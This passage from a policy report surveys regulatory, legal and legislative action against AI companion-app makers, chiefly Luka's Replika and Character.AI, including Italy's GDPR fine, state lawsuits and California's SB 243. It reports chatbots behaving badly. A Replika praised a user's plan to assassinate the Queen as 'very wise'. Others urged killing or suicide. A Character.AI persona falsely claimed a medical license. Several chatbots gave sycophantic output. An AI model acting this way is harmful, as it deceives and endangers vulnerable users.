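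The next letter was a response to internal documents showing that Meta had approved AI assistants that would "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children." In it, 44 attorneys general warned the whole industry on August 25, 2025 (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). They also cited two lawsuits over teenagers. One, against Google, alleged that a sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide, which matches Garcia's case. The other alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had suggested that a teenager should kill his parents. The attorneys general cited no incident involving Replika.

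The attorneys general also listed "Luka Inc." and "Replika" as separate recipients, at two different addresses in San Francisco, although Luka makes Replika. Anyone who had investigated Replika would have known that. The mistake suggests that someone compiled a list of well-known chatbot companies without looking closely at Luka, so its inclusion is weak evidence that any state was investigating it.

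On December 9, 2025, attorneys general sent another letter addressed to the same 13 names, again listing Luka and Replika separately. This one concerned "sycophantic and delusional" output, meaning replies that flatter users or mislead them. The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General (2025) released, cites Setzer's death, the suicide of a 16-year-old in California and several other deaths, but ties none of them to Replika. The attorneys general asked the companies to commit by January 16, 2026, to 16 changes, including independent audits, permanent warnings on the chat screen, and separating revenue decisions from safety decisions.

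The letter's objection to delusional output may matter more to Luka than its list of deaths because, read literally, it covers much of what Luka sells. The definition of delusional output includes anthropomorphic output, in which a chatbot presents itself as human. A Replika that says "I love you" could fall under that definition even when the user is an adult who is not in crisis.

Luka, Replika's developer, was left out of one demand prompted directly by the deaths. After parents whose children had died by suicide testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, its chair, Josh Hawley, demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap (*Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Replika is one of the oldest and best-known companion apps, so Luka's absence from the list suggests that the deaths did not put all such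 apps under equal suspicion.

By the end of that year, Luka was often receiving more general letters. It was one of eight companies in Senator Katie Britt's *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (2025), which cites reports of chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves. It also appears in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Gillibrand Press AI Companies to Strengthen Protections for Seniors*, a request about the safety testing of AI companions that focuses on older people. Senators now seem to write to Luka because it is well known in the industry, even when their letters have little to do with the two deaths.

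### Replika's own record

The Garante acted against Replika in February 2023, weeks before La Libre published its interview with Claire on March 28, so Pierre's death can't have prompted that decision. Journalists covering his death used Replika as an existing example of the danger. De Standaard mentioned the Italian action and recalled that in 2021 a Replika had told an Italian journalist to kill someone, and another had advised a journalist to commit suicide.

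Replika was also involved in a criminal case. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika he called Sarai, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he told it he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him, it replied, "Absolutely I do." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise."

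Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he began talking to Sarai. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) found that he had thought of it earlier in 2021 and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on November 9 and joined Replika on December 2.

The chatbot could still have strengthened his resolve. Three psychiatrists gave evidence and disagreed about whether he was psychotic. Dr. Brown, who was treating him, thought he was, and believed his loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was not psychotic, but also thought the chatbot's supportive replies may have reinforced his intentions.

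Sarai also influenced Chail's decision to surrender. On December 11 it told him that his purpose was to live. He later told police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds and decided to give himself up. Hilliard accepted that account. He concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offense but still bore significant responsibility, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital. Luka was not on trial, and Replika had not responded to the BBC by the time the BBC published its report.

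This case is stronger evidence than the Belgian one of what a companion can do to a vulnerable person. A judge examined the messages alongside six days of psychiatric testimony, while the claim about Pierre rests on his widow's account and chats she gave to the press. But the attorneys general did not mention Chail in either of their letters. They were mainly concerned with American children, and he was a British adult who surrendered before attacking anyone. Setzer was an American child whose mother filed a lawsuit and was willing to speak publicly.

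That difference probably explains why his death affected Luka more than Pierre's or even Chail's case did. Without Garcia's lawsuit, Luka would still have had to deal with the Garante, and it would probably still have received the August letter because of the Meta revelations. The FTC complaint and the senators' letter of April 2025 seem much less likely without the lawsuit. Garcia also campaigned for SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, which is harder for Luka to ignore than a letter.

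## Which regulators and courts can reach each company?

A company must obey a regulator's order or a court's injunction, but it can ignore a senator's letter. Whether a regulator or court can issue such an order depends on where the company offers its app, who it allows to use it, what it promises in its marketing, and who writes the characters.

Luka and Character Technologies differ on most of these points. Character.AI openly allowed teenagers for years, while Luka calls Replika an adult product and is in legal trouble for not keeping children out. Luka has promoted Replika as good for people's mental health, which brings Replika closer to health regulation than an app sold as entertainment. Luka also can't blame another user for a harmful persona. Luka's worst legal trouble so far has come from Italy, and Character Technologies' from US states.

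### Italy's case against Luka

The Garante acted after Italian media reported on tests of Replika. In its urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*, it found that the app asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, and did not block people who then said they were underage. The Garante also cited Luka's marketing, which promised to improve users' mood, calm their anxiety and teach them to handle stress. It reasoned that an app affecting people's moods may be riskier for those who are already fragile. It ordered Luka to stop processing the data of anyone in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there.

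In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if Luka met six conditions, including an age gate, a waiting period before a rejected user could enter a new birth date, and a plan for keeping out under-18s. Luka said its Italian version would exclude sexual conversation and limit romance to paying users, whose payment cards would serve as a second age check.

Luka's letters to the Garante also help explain why it removed erotic roleplay from Replika in 2023, which upset many users. In March of that year, Luka listed the restriction on sexual conversations among its responses to the Italian order. Luka had an obvious motive to present the change as compliance, but the letter suggests that it made the change at least partly because of regulators.

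The Garante issued its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*, two years later. It found three groups of breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in Luka's practices as they stood on February 2, 2023.

The first concerned Luka's legal grounds for using people's data. The GDPR lists six grounds, such as consent or a contract, and a company has to identify one for each use. Luka's privacy policy mentioned some grounds without tying them to particular uses. It gave none for developing the language model with users' data.

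Luka also broke the rules on transparency. Its privacy policy was available only in English, gave no period for keeping data, and did not make clear that the app was for adults. It misled users about whether their data went to the United States and whether automated systems made decisions about them.

The last group concerned age checks, which Luka did not have. Luka had declared Replika an adult service, so it had no need for children's data, and the Garante treated its collection of that data as excessive. A company that declares its service adults-only therefore has a duty to keep minors off it.

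The adults-only rule helped Luka with one charge. The Garante dropped an allegation about children's consent, saying that Luka did not offer Replika to minors. But the Garante's own 2023 order had recorded that Luka's terms of service let people aged 13 to 17 use the app with a parent's permission.

Luka's age checks still had faults in April 2025. A child could register with a false birth date, then enter the real one in the profile and keep the account. Someone who failed the age gate could open a private browser window and try again with another email address. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the age checks and the privacy policy. The selfie and identity checks in Luka's current policy go further than any measures it described to the Garante in 2023.

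The Garante's press release of May 19, 2025 put the fine at €5 million, or roughly 80,000 annual Replika subscriptions at the 2023 price. It also announced a separate inquiry into how Luka trains its model, including what personal data it uses and whether it anonymizes that data. A note on both documents refers to a pending appeal. No ruling on the appeal or outcome of the second inquiry has turned up.

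Luka had tried to move the case elsewhere by telling the Garante that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, which could have made the Dutch authority responsible. But Luka never named the Dutch company or gave its address, and its terms described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante rejected the claim and pointed out that Luka had confirmed it was serving Italian users by blocking them.

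This part of the decision also matters to Luka's rivals, because a company with no base in the EU has to deal with the data protection authority of every member state where it offers its app, and any of those authorities can act alone. Chai, Nomi and Kindroid would be in the same position if they serve Europeans without an office in the EU, though no comparable European decision against them has turned up.

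### Kentucky and Pennsylvania against Character.AI

There are no known lawsuits against Luka by a US state or over a death linked to Replika. Character Technologies has faced both kinds. Several states began investigating it after the Setzer lawsuit and identified "potential consumer protection and privacy violations," according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

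Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI and its two founders on January 8, 2026. It was the first chatbot harm case brought by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The main claim in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is that the company deceptively presented Character.AI as safe and suitable for children although it knew that characters had sexual, manipulative and otherwise harmful conversations with them.

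The other claims mostly concern data. Coleman alleges that the company used children's chats to improve its model without their parents' consent, in breach of consumer protection and privacy laws, and that it unjustly profited from them. He wants an injunction, $2,000 for each willful violation, and the money the company made from the alleged conduct. He also argues that the November 2025 ban did not solve the problem, because children can enter a false birth date and the Stories feature still shows them romance and violence.

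To win a deception case, Coleman has to show that the company misled people in Kentucky. He doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular child's death, which is the hardest question in the Setzer lawsuit. What the company knew will be important, but outsiders can't yet judge that evidence well because passages based on its confidential documents are blacked out in the public complaint.

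Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) treats Kentucky's suit against Character.AI as a model for other states. The same approach would need some changes to work against Luka, because much of Kentucky's case concerns children whom Character.AI knowingly admitted, and Luka could answer that it bans children. A state could more easily challenge Luka's health claims, since it could do so on behalf of adults.

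On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania's Department of State and medical board accused Character Technologies of practicing medicine without a license. The case rests on a conversation between a state investigator and a character called Emilie, whose description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The investigator said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment, and said that judging whether medication might help was "within my remit as a Doctor."

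Emilie also claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid license number. The character had received about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

According to the law firm Dechert, the company's defense is that its characters are fictional and every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. A user who knows that Emilie is invented can't reasonably rely on her advice. That would be a good defense against a patient seeking damages, but it is weaker here because Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act lets the board stop unlicensed practice without showing that anyone was hurt. A disclaimer is also less effective when the character, asked directly whether it is licensed, says it is.

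According to Dechert, a user created Emilie, but nothing in the complaint indicates that the user supplied the license number. The company's model most likely made up the number during the conversation.

Pennsylvania wants a court order to stop characters from posing as medical professionals, and it is not asking for damages. A judge scheduled a hearing for May 28, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. No result of that hearing has turned up, and neither has any ruling in Kentucky's case.

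Character Technologies' bankruptcy doesn't necessarily stop either suit. A Chapter 11 filing freezes most lawsuits against a company, but US bankruptcy law exempts suits by governments enforcing public protection laws. Kentucky could still win an injunction and have a court set the penalty, but it would have to seek payment through the bankruptcy along with other creditors. Coleman asked for an injunction that also covers the company's successors, but the terms of the sale may determine whether it would bind Smirks and Pangs.

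### Demands for information

Of the five companies, only Character Technologies received one of the orders the FTC issued in September 2025. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so receiving an order is not evidence of wrongdoing.

On October 16, 2025, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to Chai Research, Character Technologies, Glimpse AI and Chub AI, another companion provider. When it announced the notices, eSafety said the companies had to explain how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and images, and from material about suicide and self-harm. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers the companies' conduct from July through September 2025.

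eSafety did not send notices to Luka or Kindroid. It chose companies it considered popular, and Replika would also fit that description, so the lack of a notice to Luka doesn't mean eSafety had checked Replika and found it safe.

eSafety reported that the answers revealed safety gaps and that all four companies had made or promised changes by March 2026. Character.AI introduced age assurance for Australian users and removed chat for under-18s. Glimpse AI committed to further age measures for Nomi. Chai Research stopped offering free chats with companions and required a subscription. Chub AI blocked Australian users.

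eSafety can't take credit for all of this. Character.AI announced its worldwide ban on open-ended chat for minors less than two weeks after the notices, when it was already under pressure in the United States. Chai's change is also not really an age check. A subscription makes access harder for a child without a payment card, as Luka had argued in Italy, but a teenager with one can still get in. The companies did have a strong reason to cooperate. A company that defies a direction to comply with Australia's enforceable safety codes risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, several times Luka's Italian fine.

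In Britain, the rules that apply can depend on who created the character. The Online Safety Act covers services where users encounter content from other users. In an open letter in November 2024, the regulator Ofcom explained that this includes sites where people make and share chatbots. Character.AI and Chai clearly fit that description. A private conversation with a Replika fits it much less well, although the Act's separate rules on pornography can apply to a company's own chatbot. Research for this report found no Ofcom penalty against any of these companies.

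### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines companion chatbots broadly enough to cover all five apps. It applies to systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A company must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think the chatbot was human. It must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

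SB 243's most important feature is its private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for a regulator. They can seek an injunction, their legal costs, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. They still have to show that the violation injured them, which could raise the same problem of causation as the Setzer case for a family whose child has died. The law does not assign enforcement to a particular agency, but California's attorney general can pursue violations under the state's unfair competition law.

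New York's law, in force since November 5, 2025, leaves enforcement to the state attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. Companies must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also remind every user that the companion isn't human when a conversation starts and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires the three-hour reminder only for users the company knows are minors.

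By July 2026, twelve states had chatbot laws. Some states also regulate AI therapy, and *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These laws could affect Character.AI because its users create "therapist" characters, and Luka because users can give a Replika the role of therapist, according to the Garante's decision. Luka now states that Replika is not a health service, which may help, but a regulator could compare that statement with the company's advertising and with what the chatbot tells users.

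New York may bar the defense that Character Technologies is using in Pennsylvania. The state senate passed bill S7263A on May 26, 2026, and sent it to the Assembly. According to Dechert, the bill would not let a company escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Replika's users choose an app that Luka advertises as an AI companion, so this duty may change little for them. It could matter more when a character claims to be a real person. Companies that breach it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

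The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would go much further than SB 243. The version that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. Asking for a birth date would no longer be enough, so Luka would have to check all its US users instead of only those whose age it doubts.

### What SB 243 requires of Replika

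If an adult in California tells their Replika that they want to die, the app must refer them to a crisis service such as a suicide hotline. Luka must already have a procedure for preventing the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and must have published its details online. Without such a procedure, Luka may not let the chatbot talk to users.

Starting in July 2027, SB 243 will require Luka to report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals it made, without identifying anyone. The law does not require Luka to end the conversation, alert staff or call emergency services.

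If Luka knows that the user is 15, the crisis procedure stays the same, but Luka has three more duties. It must tell the user that Replika is AI, even if nobody could mistake it for a person. During a long conversation, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop Replika from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct.

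Luka's own rules are stricter, since it promises to block users under 18 and delete their accounts. If it did so immediately, a suicidal 15-year-old could lose the companion they had just confided in. SB 243 has no rule for that situation. Luka could at least show the crisis referral before closing the account.

The extra duties also depend on what Luka knows. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 25 at sign-up does not trigger them unless Luka learns their real age. If the user later types "I'm 15" and only an automated filter notices, a court might have to decide whether the company knew. This knowledge requirement gives companies a reason not to look hard for minors, although the Garante's order gives Luka a reason to look for them.

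| Company | Findings of a breach | Lawsuits | Information demands | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luka | Garante, 2025: €5 million fine, appeal noted as pending | None found | Garante, 2025, on model training | US senators and attorneys general, 2025 |
| Character Technologies | None found | Families, including Setzer's (several settled); Kentucky and Pennsylvania, 2026 | FTC and eSafety, 2025 | US senators and attorneys general, 2025 |
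| Chai Research | None found | None found | eSafety, 2025 | US senators and attorneys general, 2025 |
| Glimpse AI (Nomi) | None found | None found | eSafety, 2025 | Attorneys general, 2025 |
| Kindroid | None found | None found | None found | None found |
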